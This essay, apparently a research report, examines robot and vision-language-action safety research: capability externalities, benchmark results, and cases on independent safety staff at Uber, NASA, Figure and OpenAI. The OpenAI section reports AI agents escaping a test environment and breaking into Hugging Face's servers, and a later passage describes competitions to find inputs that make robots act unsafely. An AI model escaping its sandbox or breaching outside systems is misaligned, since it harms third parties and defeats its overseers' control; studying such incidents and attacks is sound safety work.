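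Häon and Stocking caution that many interpretability methods may not work on the action experts that generate movements in some VLAs. A researcher could still interpret the larger model that feeds the action expert, but would not know how the expert used the information. Sparse autoencoders also need a lot of varied data, and the open robot datasets are small and narrow.

### Physical skill without robot data

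Alt and colleagues believe robot models need their own safety methods, largely because of the embodiment hypothesis. This holds that a system learns some abilities, such as a basic grasp of how objects behave, more efficiently if it has a body. They would therefore reconsider if strong physical skills emerged from text alone. They note that π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, copes well with unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but that its web-trained starting model was not enough for this and needed further training on a mixture that included data from many other robots.

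GPT-6 Astra weakens this argument. Zhu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA report in which it had a much higher success rate than π0.5 on a set of simulated tasks, although each call to the model took about 285 times as long. In another test, it usually put a block in a bowl successfully but was poor at fitting puzzle pieces. This falls short of what Alt and colleagues asked for, since GPT-6 Astra learned from images as well as text and is still clumsy at precise work. But the results show that a model can acquire useful physical skills without a body. They also weaken one of Häon and Stocking's reasons for treating robots separately, that language models perform too poorly to control robots directly.

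Alt and colleagues' condition may not settle whether safety research carries over, because GPT-6 Astra gained physical skill from its general training yet refused nothing in Sun and Zhang's safety tests. Even if a text-only model learned to use a robot's hands, someone would still have to train it to recognise when it should not use them. The companies that train general-purpose models would have to do most of that work, because a robot maker that rents such a model can check its actions but can't easily retrain it. Robot safety researchers could still supply the dangerous scenes, examples of refusal and physical tests that chatbot companies have had little reason to produce.

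## Whether safety research speeds up capability or slows it down

Robot safety researchers who supply AI companies with dangerous scenes and physical tests also give them material that could make robots more capable. From recordings of a pan starting to tip, for example, a robot can learn to serve soup without spilling it as well as to avoid scalding anyone. Some people who study AI risk see this as a reason to keep safety and capability research well apart, since safety researchers might hasten the dangers they want to prevent. Others consider the side effects small, or even useful.

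### The rule of minimal externalities

The argument for keeping safety research separate starts from differential technological development. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, defines this as accelerating safety features while slowing the development of more dangerous ones. On this view, whether safeguards arrive before the dangers matters more than the overall speed of progress.

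*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) turned this idea into a rule for individual projects. Hendrycks and Mazeika worry mainly that very powerful AI could permanently curtail humanity's potential. They imagine a researcher who starts with model A and wants to improve its score on a safety measure. The researcher might produce model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. Model C may not reduce the overall danger, because greater intelligence can help a system avoid accidents but also make it more destructive. Model C's extra capability is a capability externality.

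Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure a method's effect on both safety and general capability. They say a method should at least improve the balance between the two, and preferably have almost no effect on capability. Their example is anomaly detection, which means recognising inputs unlike the training data. More accurate image models tend to be better at it, but some methods improve it without making the model much more accurate. They don't regard capability research as bad, and they want safety researchers to cooperate with capability researchers as security engineers do with other software engineers.

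They use "general capability" to mean things like reasoning, planning and accuracy on typical tasks. A robot that spills less soup is more useful without being noticeably more intelligent, so the rule permits plenty of robot safety research. It would permit less if general AI emerged from robotics, as Häon and Stocking think it might, because teaching robots how objects behave would then count as general capability research.

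### The case for accepting some capability gains

Critics reply that the rule can favour the wrong project. Suppose that one project would yield 1 unit of safety and no capability, while another would take the same work and yield 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. A researcher avoiding externalities would choose the project with a tenth of the safety. It would be better to estimate the net value of each project:

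net value = S − xC

S is the gain in safety, C is the gain in capability, and x is the harm from each unit of capability, measured in units of safety. The project that adds 10 units of safety is better when x is below 9.

Critics also doubt that safety researchers speed up capability much. Suppose a tenth of AI researchers work on safety and ignore the side effects of their work. Adding that many capability researchers might speed up progress by only 3%, because they would duplicate one another's work and compete for computing power. Safety researchers aren't trying to speed it up, so their effect would probably be below 1%. These figures are guesses, and one influential idea could make the effect larger than this. For example, safety researchers helped develop the training on human feedback that turned language models into popular chatbots.

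Defenders of the rule can answer that nobody knows the value of x, and that researchers whose careers depend on a project will tend to underestimate it. A strict rule gives those researchers less room to persuade themselves that x is low.

A more sweeping objection is that safety research needs capability research. A forum post, *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position isn't discussed more*, argues that nobody can work out how to control a kind of AI that they don't yet understand. Language models, for example, let researchers study a real system that invents confident answers to questions it can't answer. The post suggests doing capability research early, while computing power still limits progress, so that researchers have more time to study each advance. One commenter replies that this works only if early research makes progress more gradual, because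 if it just brings powerful AI forward by some years, safety researchers lose those years. Another compares AI development to improving an engine by trial and error, which teaches the builder little unless someone opens the engine and measures what happens inside.

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that some safety problems may require more capable systems, but they expect other people to build those systems anyway. That seems right for robots. The researchers who tested the VLA π0 on hazardous tasks needed the model to exist, but they didn't have to invent it. Investors are putting billions into robot models, so safety researchers rarely need to advance capability to have something to study.

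Robot safety can be a separate line of research even if its researchers work closely with those who build capabilities. An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes how people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and compares the result to oil companies and environmentalists going to the same parties. According to the essay, safety advocates still have little reason to turn against AI companies, because hostility would do most damage to the companies that listen, and safety researchers could lose funding and access to the newest models. Robot safety researchers would also lose access to robots.

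### What "Safetywashing" measured

Hendrycks later joined a team that examined whether common safety tests measure anything different from capability. Their paper, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), is named for the practice of presenting advances in capability as advances in safety. The team collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted combination of test scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.

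Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse order. They arranged every test so that a higher score meant a safer model:

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
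| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

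The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so researchers learned little new from a safety test whose correlation with capability was above that level. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. They also found that people were poor at predicting which tests these would be. More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved worse in the text games. Robot tests have since shown a similar gap between answering questions about danger and acting safely.

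The choice of score can also matter more than the subject of the test. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Across language models, one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another, root-mean-square calibration error, had only a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score partly measures accuracy because it includes a term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate.

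The study compared models and didn't test the effect of applying a safety method to one. A method can improve a score that correlates highly with capability without making the model more capable. Ren and colleagues concluded, more modestly, that problems which shrink as models improve need less attention from safety researchers than problems that persist or get worse. The models they studied, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are several generations old, and some of the correlations may have changed.

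### Are more capable robots safer?

A more recent study makes a similar comparison for robots. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, recorded robot policies doing standard simulated tasks and checked the recordings against up to eight rules. A run was unsafe if, for example, the robot pressed on something with more than 200 N, moved a bystander object by more than 5 mm, or tilted what it was carrying by more than 15 degrees. Five policies attempted the same 900 runs of kitchen tasks:

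| Policy | Tasks completed | Runs without a violation | Completed with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | 43.1% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 51.0% | 24.6% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 51.2% | 30.4% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 48.9% | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 50.1% | 37.7% |

Task completion almost doubled across these policies, but the share of safe runs hardly changed. In a separate comparison of other policies on easier tabletop tasks, success and safety had a correlation of 70%. Most of that correlation came from differences in task difficulty, since hard tasks produce more failures and more safety violations. The correlation was much weaker among policies doing the same set of tasks.

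This is surprising because the rules mostly concern clumsiness, which one might expect capability research to fix. Fan and colleagues suggest that policies learn to reach the goal, but nothing in their training or evaluation penalises doing so roughly. The result is limited because the simulations contained no people and one rule may be too strict for the task of moving an object from a drawer to a counter, where every successful run by every policy broke it.

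The researchers then tried to make one policy, π0.5, safer. They collected 607 pairs of successful runs that began in the same position, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. In new attempts at those tasks, the share of runs without a violation rose from 85.0% to an average of 90.8% over three attempts, while task completion fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. This is close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika want from safety research, since the policy became safer without becoming more capable.

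### Why safety is expensive in one test and free in another

Two other robot experiments seem to give opposite answers about whether making a robot safer makes it less capable. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models as planners for a simulated household robot in 161 scenarios with 388 hazards, many of which appeared only as the robot worked. For example, a robot fetching a plate might open the cabinet, find the plate dirty, and have to wipe it before putting an apple on it.

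With only a general reminder to consider hazards, the models often finished tasks unsafely. The researchers then instructed them to identify the hazards first and include precautions in their plans. On average, the models satisfied 9.3 percentage points more of the safety conditions, but completed 9.4 points fewer tasks. In a third version, the prompt listed the safety conditions outright. The table shows the tasks completed, with those completed safely in brackets:

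| Model | General reminder | Identify hazards first | Conditions listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% (34%) | 54% (34%) | 76% (68%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% (39%) | 56% (34%) | 84% (66%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% (43%) | 75% (53%) | 66% (59%) |

GPT-4o completed far fewer tasks when it had to identify hazards first, but it completed just as many safely. On balance, it lost only tasks it would have completed unsafely, and whether that is a loss of capability depends on whether serving food on a dirty plate counts as a success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, completed fewer tasks safely. When given a list of the safety conditions, both models completed about twice as many tasks safely as with the general reminder, and GPT-4o recovered most of its overall success. Their main difficulty was recognising the hazards, and research that fixed this would also make the robot better at its job.

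Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained a policy to find and pick up objects in simulated homes, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy through repeated practice. They set up the training as a constrained problem:

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ b

R is the average reward that policy π earns for its task. C measures its average unsafe behaviour, such as repeated collisions, damage to fragile objects and touching a hot stove, and b is the most allowed. In practice, training maximises R − λC and keeps adjusting the weight λ, raising it while C exceeds b. The designer therefore chooses the limit b instead of guessing the right penalty.

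The comparison was with FLaRe, an earlier method that trained for task success alone, and with FLaRe-RS, apparently a version with a fixed penalty for violations. Each entry gives the success rate and then the average cost of violations:

| Task | FLaRe | FLaRe-RS | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
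| Find and fetch an object | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA reduced total safety violations by about 84% compared with FLaRe and had a higher success rate on every task. FLaRe-RS was safer than FLaRe on two tasks but had a lower success rate on both, so whether safety training reduces capability seems to depend on the training method as well as the kind of hazard.

Several differences could explain why safety reduced task performance so much more in IS-Bench than in SafeVLA. Lu and colleagues changed only the prompt in IS-Bench, while Zhang and colleagues trained SafeVLA's policy for both safety and task success. The simulator also identified violations during SafeVLA's training, whereas the planners in IS-Bench had to detect hazards themselves. Perhaps most importantly, precautions in IS-Bench usually add steps, such as switching off the stove, and each step is another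 chance to fail. In SafeVLA, hitting furniture or getting stuck in a corner is unsafe and also slows the robot down, so avoiding collisions helps it finish. Safety is likely to reduce task performance less when the unsafe behaviour also hinders the task than when it is a shortcut.

Later methods have improved safety and capability together. *ShieldVLA* (2026) describes a method that has the robot pursue its task in safe states and focus on recovery when it nears unsafe ones. Across five sets of tasks, it cut the penalty for safety violations by a further 57% on average compared with SafeVLA, and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a policy with a video world model that predicts both the safety penalty and the task reward for its actions. Improving that world model for safety will probably improve the robot's performance too. As *Vision-Language-Action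 Safety* points out, SafeVLA's method combines the task and the safety limits in a single training objective, so a safety team using it is necessarily also training the robot to do its job.

### A safer robot and a larger fleet

Some safety work, such as SafeVLA, improves the robot. Other safety work limits it, as when a speed cap slows an arm or a safety filter blocks useful actions. Researchers can observe these effects in a laboratory and weigh them against the gain in safety. Safety work can also lead companies to deploy more robots, an effect that no laboratory test will show. This can happen even if the robots become no more capable, because customers, insurers and regulators will accept a safe robot where they would refuse a dangerous one.

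The following numbers are invented. A company has 10,000 household robots, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone in a year. Safety researchers reduce the risk tenfold, and the fleet then grows twentyfold. The last row assumes that the fleet would have grown fivefold without the safety work:

| Case | Robots | Risk per robot per year | Expected injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
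| Later, with the safety work | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| Later, without it | 50,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |

Expected injuries double even though each robot is ten times safer, but the safety work still prevents 30 injuries a year. It would increase injuries only if the fleet would have stayed below 20,000 robots without it. Judging the research therefore requires estimating how much of the fleet's growth it caused, which can't be done from sales figures alone.

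Counting injuries also leaves out the dangerous work that some of the extra robots would take over from people, much as driverless taxis replace human drivers, who crash more often. A household that buys one robot faces a tenth of the former risk, however many its neighbours buy.

The more worrying case is when the robots seem safer than they are. Suppose the company's tests show a tenfold reduction in risk, but the real risk has only halved because the tests missed many hazards. If the fleet still grows to 200,000, it will cause 100 injuries a year, twice as many as without the safety work. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the related objection that safety research could create false confidence and lead companies to release systems too early. They answer that people should guard against this, as in other industries, but that it is no reason to stop the research. For robots, this would mean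 checking injury rates as the fleet grows and slowing sales if the rates are higher than the tests predicted. Research on better tests is especially valuable because it makes a mistaken expansion less likely.

### Publishing some results and withholding others

Alt and colleagues accept that methods for evaluating, monitoring and aligning robots could also speed up capability. But they argue that a well-chosen research agenda and selective publication could help safety advance faster than other technology. For instance, a lab might publish its finding that a robot carries hot liquids over people. If it also found a training method that greatly improves the robot's grip, it might share that method with only a few manufacturers or keep it private.

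Withholding a method does slow capability research somewhat. A commenter on the forum post about capability research argues that published work adds much more than private work to the stock of knowledge anyone can use to build powerful AI. But the delay lasts only until somebody else finds the same method, which may not take long with so many capability researchers. Withholding a safety method also doesn't limit the number of robots in use, because a manufacturer that receives the method privately can still use it to sell more of them.

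Secrecy harms a small field. The ShieldVLA researchers could measure their improvement against SafeVLA because the SafeVLA method had been published, and Zhang and colleagues also released their models, data and test environment. Robot makers can't adopt a method they have never heard of, and regulators can't ask for it. Publication also lets outsiders check results, as a second research group did with the pain limits for robot contact.

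Sharing results privately with leading manufacturers also gives them an advantage, although Alt and colleagues themselves worry that robots will concentrate economic power in very few companies. And a lab would have to predict which results help capability most, a kind of guess that Ren and colleagues found unreliable.

Withholding research makes most sense as an exception, for methods that greatly increase capability and add little to safety. Researchers could identify these methods by measuring both effects before publication, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. SafeVLA would not be withheld, because it reduced violations by 84% while raising success by about 3 percentage points on average. Hazard tests and records of failures would rarely be withheld either, and they are what other safety researchers, manufacturers and regulators most need to see.

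## Whether independent safety staff make safer machines

Hazard tests and failure records prevent injuries only if somebody acts on them. The people who decide whether to act often have a launch date to meet, so some organisations give safety work to staff who are not responsible for the launch. These staff can be independent in one or more ways: they may report to a different manager, have a budget that the project can't cut, or be able to stop a test or a release.

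Most of the evidence on whether independence helps comes from accidents and disputes. Official investigators have examined Uber's self-driving tests and NASA's space shuttle. The robot maker Figure and the AI company OpenAI are in disputes with safety staff they dismissed, and outsiders have little evidence about each dismissal beyond the two sides' conflicting accounts.

### How independent an assessor must be

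Functional safety standards already require some independence, and they require more of it when a failure could do more harm. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related electronic systems, an assessor has to judge whether a machine's protective functions are adequate. The assessor must have access to everyone involved and to all the relevant information, and finishes by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. The minimum independence depends on what could happen if the functions failed:

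| Possible consequence | Who may assess |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Another person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Another person or another department |
| Several deaths | Another department or another organisation |
| Very many deaths | Another organisation |

"Another person" means someone with no direct responsibility for the work, and "another organisation" means one with separate management and resources. Where the table gives two options, the company should favour the stricter one if it has little experience with similar designs, or if the design is unusually complex or new. A household robot that could kill one person would belong in the second row. Since a learned policy is complex and new, its assessor should probably come from another department at least.

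ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has a similar scale. Engineers first rate each hazard using much the same factors as in the risk assessment for a factory robot. At the highest rating, the assessor must be independent of the department that did the work, with regard to management, resources and authority to release the product. One level down, the assessor need only be outside the team and report to a different direct superior.

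Both standards apply these grades to the people who check the work. The designers still have to make the machine safe and fix any fault the assessor finds. The grades seem to rest on the judgment of the committees that wrote them, since nobody appears to have compared accident rates under different degrees of independence.

### A test car in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees in early 2018, but no safety department and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing its cars on public roads. The head of operations assessed that risk alongside other duties. On the evening of 18 March, one of the cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

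The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates such accidents without assigning legal blame. According to its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict where she was going. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk.

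Uber's software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. The company's engineers had designed this delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in a real emergency. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit a woman at 39 mph.

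People in different parts of Uber had information that pointed to this danger. The test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber's trainers taught operators to watch for them. But the developers had not designed the software to handle such pedestrians. The engineers had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, because its radar might interfere with Uber's own. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly to run more cars. A camera recorded each operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, but their checks between April 2017 and February 2018 had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

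A safety manager with access to all this could have seen that several protections had weakened at once. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". It also cited the pedestrian's actions and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. The investigators criticised many missing practices together, so we can't tell from their findings how much a separate safety department would have achieved by itself.

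After the crash, Uber set up such a department under someone with long experience in safety management. It took over the operational safety and training teams, making them independent of the people developing and testing the software. Any employee could raise a safety concern and ask to stop testing. Uber also put a second person back in each car, left the factory-fitted braking on and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a later version of the software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

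Better software might therefore have saved the woman without any change to the organisation, although nobody knows whether Uber would have improved it so soon if she had not died. The new department also had a much easier job at first, because when testing resumed in December 2018 the cars drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from a limit of 45. Another developer has since acquired the unit, according to NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, so the reorganisation cannot be judged on a long record.

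### Columbia and the right to grant waivers

NASA had safety staff when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had damaged the wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, an inquiry had warned NASA about its safety organisation, describing a "silent safety" system that lacked money, staff, independence and authority.

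The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find that NASA had replaced its earlier safety programme with a much stronger one. Instead, it found overconfident managers who relied on cumbersome regulations rather than the fundamentals of safety, and only a remnant of the former safety programme. NASA's safety staff were not enough because they still lacked authority and independence.

One problem was that the shuttle programme controlled its own technical requirements and could waive them. Foam had come off the tank on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had gradually accepted it. A team under pressure to launch can easily treat a familiar defect as normal. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported for Flight International.

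The board recommended that NASA create an independent technical engineering authority, whose proposed powers are reproduced by Spaceflight Now. The authority alone could grant waivers from technical standards, and it would decide which events counted as anomalies. It would also run the hazard reporting systems and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the shuttle's schedule or costs. The authority would thus have had its own information, its own money and a say over launches, which is much more than organisational separation.

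NASA had to prepare a detailed plan for the authority before flying again. It also founded an Engineering and Safety Center, which it described in 2004 as providing independent testing, analysis and review across the agency. According to BTW Media, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to carry out before returning to flight. The group could report that work was unfinished, but it could not forbid the launch. NASA launched the shuttle Discovery in July 2005, and the tank shed another large piece of foam. The agency then paused flights again and redesigned the tank.

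NASA later reorganised the technical authority but kept the principle that people outside a programme should be able to challenge its decisions. The shuttle made 22 flights after Columbia, the last in 2011, and every crew returned safely. This is weaker evidence for the new arrangements than it may seem. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights. If the risk had stayed exactly the same, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been:

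(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68

NASA would probably have had a clean record even if the reforms had done nothing. It had also changed the tank and other equipment, and even a much longer record would not have separated the authority's effect from theirs.

### Figure's head of product safety

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots for factories and homes. He had more than 20 years of experience in robot safety, according to Kalil in *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. Figure dismissed him in September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that he sued in a federal court in November, claiming that the company had fired him days after he raised safety concerns with its executives.

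Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarizes the complaint. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was a contractor with experience in chip manufacturing. The chief executive, Brett Adcock, and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved a safety plan but allegedly said they disliked written product requirements. If so, Gruendel had good reason to worry, because an assessor needs written requirements to test a robot against.

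In July 2025 Gruendel measured how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit, using a method similar to the impact tests for collaborative robots. According to the complaint, the impact was twenty times the threshold of pain and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel says he warned Adcock, received no reply, and then told Edelberg to keep staff away from the robots. The complaint also describes a malfunctioning robot that punched a refrigerator and narrowly missed an employee, leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the refrigerator's steel door.

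The complaint alleges that Gruendel's weekly safety meetings with Adcock, the chief executive, became fortnightly, then monthly, then quarterly, according to Futurism. *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), by the law firm DDG, summarises a further claim that the company removed a safety feature for aesthetic reasons without the safety staff's approval. If this is true, Gruendel had a senior title but could not block a design change, let alone a release.

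Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that the company would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to the complaint, Figure raised his salary by $10,000 a year the day after he carried out the impact tests, and when it dismissed him, it told him the reason was a "change in direction". If true, these details make poor performance a less convincing explanation. California law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, although the employer can rebut the presumption. None of the claims had gone to trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026).

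Figure also planned a separate safety organisation, the Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety, which Gruendel announced in early 2025, according to Robotics 24/7's *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*. heise's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots* reports that the centre's engineers were going to test whether the robots stayed stable, recognised people and animals, and could move out of the way. It is unclear what became of the centre after Gruendel left. It would have been part of Figure and tested Figure's own robots, so its independence would have depended on the same executives.

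The company is preparing to put robots in homes. It reported in September 2026 that its robots had completed the task in 237 of 420 trials, held in 30 homes where they had not trained. That figure measures how often the robots succeeded, but not how many of the other 183 trials were dangerous. Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Adcock has promised to sell robots to consumers only once they are proven safe and reliable, and that no independent party has tested the company's home demonstrations.

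### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI has tried both separating safety work and spreading it out. In 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned in May 2024 and said it had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. The company then closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that by April 2025 a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, was in charge of safety governance, while several teams shared the work on catastrophic risks.

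The recent dispute followed a security failure that OpenAI revealed in July 2026, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Around the start of October, it dismissed three safety and alignment researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

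The three researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for their safety work. Korbak, who was the main technical contact for METR, says that the company objected to how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says that talking to METR was his job. Balesni says that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three asked the company to keep working with outside evaluators, preserve people's ability to monitor its models and let its safety researchers talk openly with others.

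OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation.

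Both sides could be partly right. An outside evaluator needs confidential information to do useful work, and an employee who supplies it could break a company rule in good faith. But OpenAI has not said publicly what the three did, so outsiders can't tell whether this happened. The remaining researchers may not know either. If they don't know which conversations led to the dismissals, the cautious choice is to talk less to outsiders, even if OpenAI had good reasons for its decision.

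Reporting to a safety manager evidently didn't protect Korbak, who says OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. Neither account suggests that the three researchers could stop a release themselves. They could help outsiders learn about a failure, but this kind of independence lasts only as long as the company permits it.

### Counting only the failures

These cases are a poor sample of organisations that build dangerous machines. Investigators rarely examine a company where nothing went wrong, and a safety manager who persuades the chief executive to delay a product has no reason to sue. There could therefore be many companies where safety staff prevented accidents, and many that had no safety staff and were lucky, with little record of either.

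If nine out of ten robotics start-ups had no independent safety staff, about nine out of ten accidents would happen at those companies even if such staff made no difference. An investigator who visited only companies that had accidents would almost always find no independent safety staff, and might easily conclude that their absence was the cause. Testing whether safety staff help would require comparing accident rates at companies with and without them, taking into account what their robots do and how much people use them. Even that comparison could mislead, because managers who care about safety are more likely both to hire safety staff and to listen to engineers. Waymo has dedicated safety researchers and a good record, but its managers' concern for safety could explain both.

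Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight. A company has hundreds of things it could check and can't know beforehand which one will matter, but after a crash, its failure to watch camera recordings looks like an obvious omission. Uber's case is still persuasive because investigators could trace how the omission mattered. The operator was breaking a rule that supervisors had a tool to enforce, and the supervisors had already caught others breaking it. Detailed cases are good evidence of how safety work fails, but they can't show how often it fails or how many accidents an independent department would prevent.

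### When safety becomes someone else's job

When Google, Meta and OpenAI dissolved or scattered their safety teams, they argued that safety work should be done throughout the company rather than in an isolated team, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Critics answered that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources and a voice in decisions. The companies had an obvious interest in making their argument, but isolating safety staff does have costs.

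One problem with independence is that reviewers may lack information the engineers have. Engineers learn about many hazards while building the machine, often before anything has gone wrong. A safety reviewer who arrives at the end may have only the documents the engineers chose to write. For example, a reviewer might read that a robot stops when it detects a child but never hear that the detector struggles in dim kitchens, because the engineer who noticed this wasn't at the reviewer's meeting. The access rules in IEC 61508 are meant to prevent such gaps, but a reviewer still has to know what to ask.

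Isolation can also reduce safety staff's influence. Sinha and colleagues argue that some design decisions are hard to reverse. Safety staff who learn of a bad one late may have to choose between delaying the whole product and accepting the risk. If they object often, managers can stop inviting them to meetings, as Figure allegedly did with Gruendel. Leike's team had its own leaders and a promised budget, but it depended on the company for computing power.

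Finally, engineers may take fewer precautions if they expect another department to catch their mistakes. There seems to be little direct evidence of how often this happens, but the Tempe crash shows the same pattern between a machine and its operator. Uber's software delayed braking because the operator was supposed to step in. The operator was watching television, relying on the software to drive. The NTSB points out that people become worse at monitoring an automated system as it becomes more reliable. A design team with an excellent safety department could grow complacent in a similar way.

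Uber's problem with its radars suggests how to limit these drawbacks. An independent safety manager could have refused to let the cars drive with their factory-fitted braking switched off. But only the engineers, working with Volvo, could stop the radars from interfering with that braking, and they did so after the crash by changing the radars' frequency. If the safety manager had been able to stop the tests and the engineers had remained responsible for making them safe, each would have had a reason to involve the other early. For a household robot, safety staff would attend design meetings and see failure records as they come in. Someone outside the product team would set the safety staff's budget and decide with them whether the robot may enter a home.

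## How a robot safety research track could be organised

Safety staff inside a robot company can influence its designs, but they depend on the company for their budget, their jobs and their permission to talk to outsiders. Other kinds of organisation avoid some of these problems, but they may have no robots to test and usually can't stop anyone from selling a dangerous robot.

### Six places to do the research

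The Physical AI Safety Institute plans to run fellowships, workshops and a course rather than be a research lab. In *The case for physical AI safety*, Häon and Stocking describe a 12-week fellowship modelled on MATS, an established fellowship for AI safety researchers. Each fellow would receive a stipend, computing power, access to physical robots and a mentor who defines the problem area. The Institute also wants to hold two workshops a year alongside robotics conferences. Some would be competitions, for example to find the smallest change to an image or an instruction that makes a robot do something unsafe. The Institute's staff would then run the finalists' entries on real robots. A free online course would follow in 2027, so that it can draw on the first fellowships and competitions.

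The Institute began with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. At the end of August 2026, it was inviting people to register interest in the fellowship. Häon (2026), in *[CFP] CoRL 2026*, called for papers for the Institute's first workshop, set for 12 November in Austin, and welcomed negative results.

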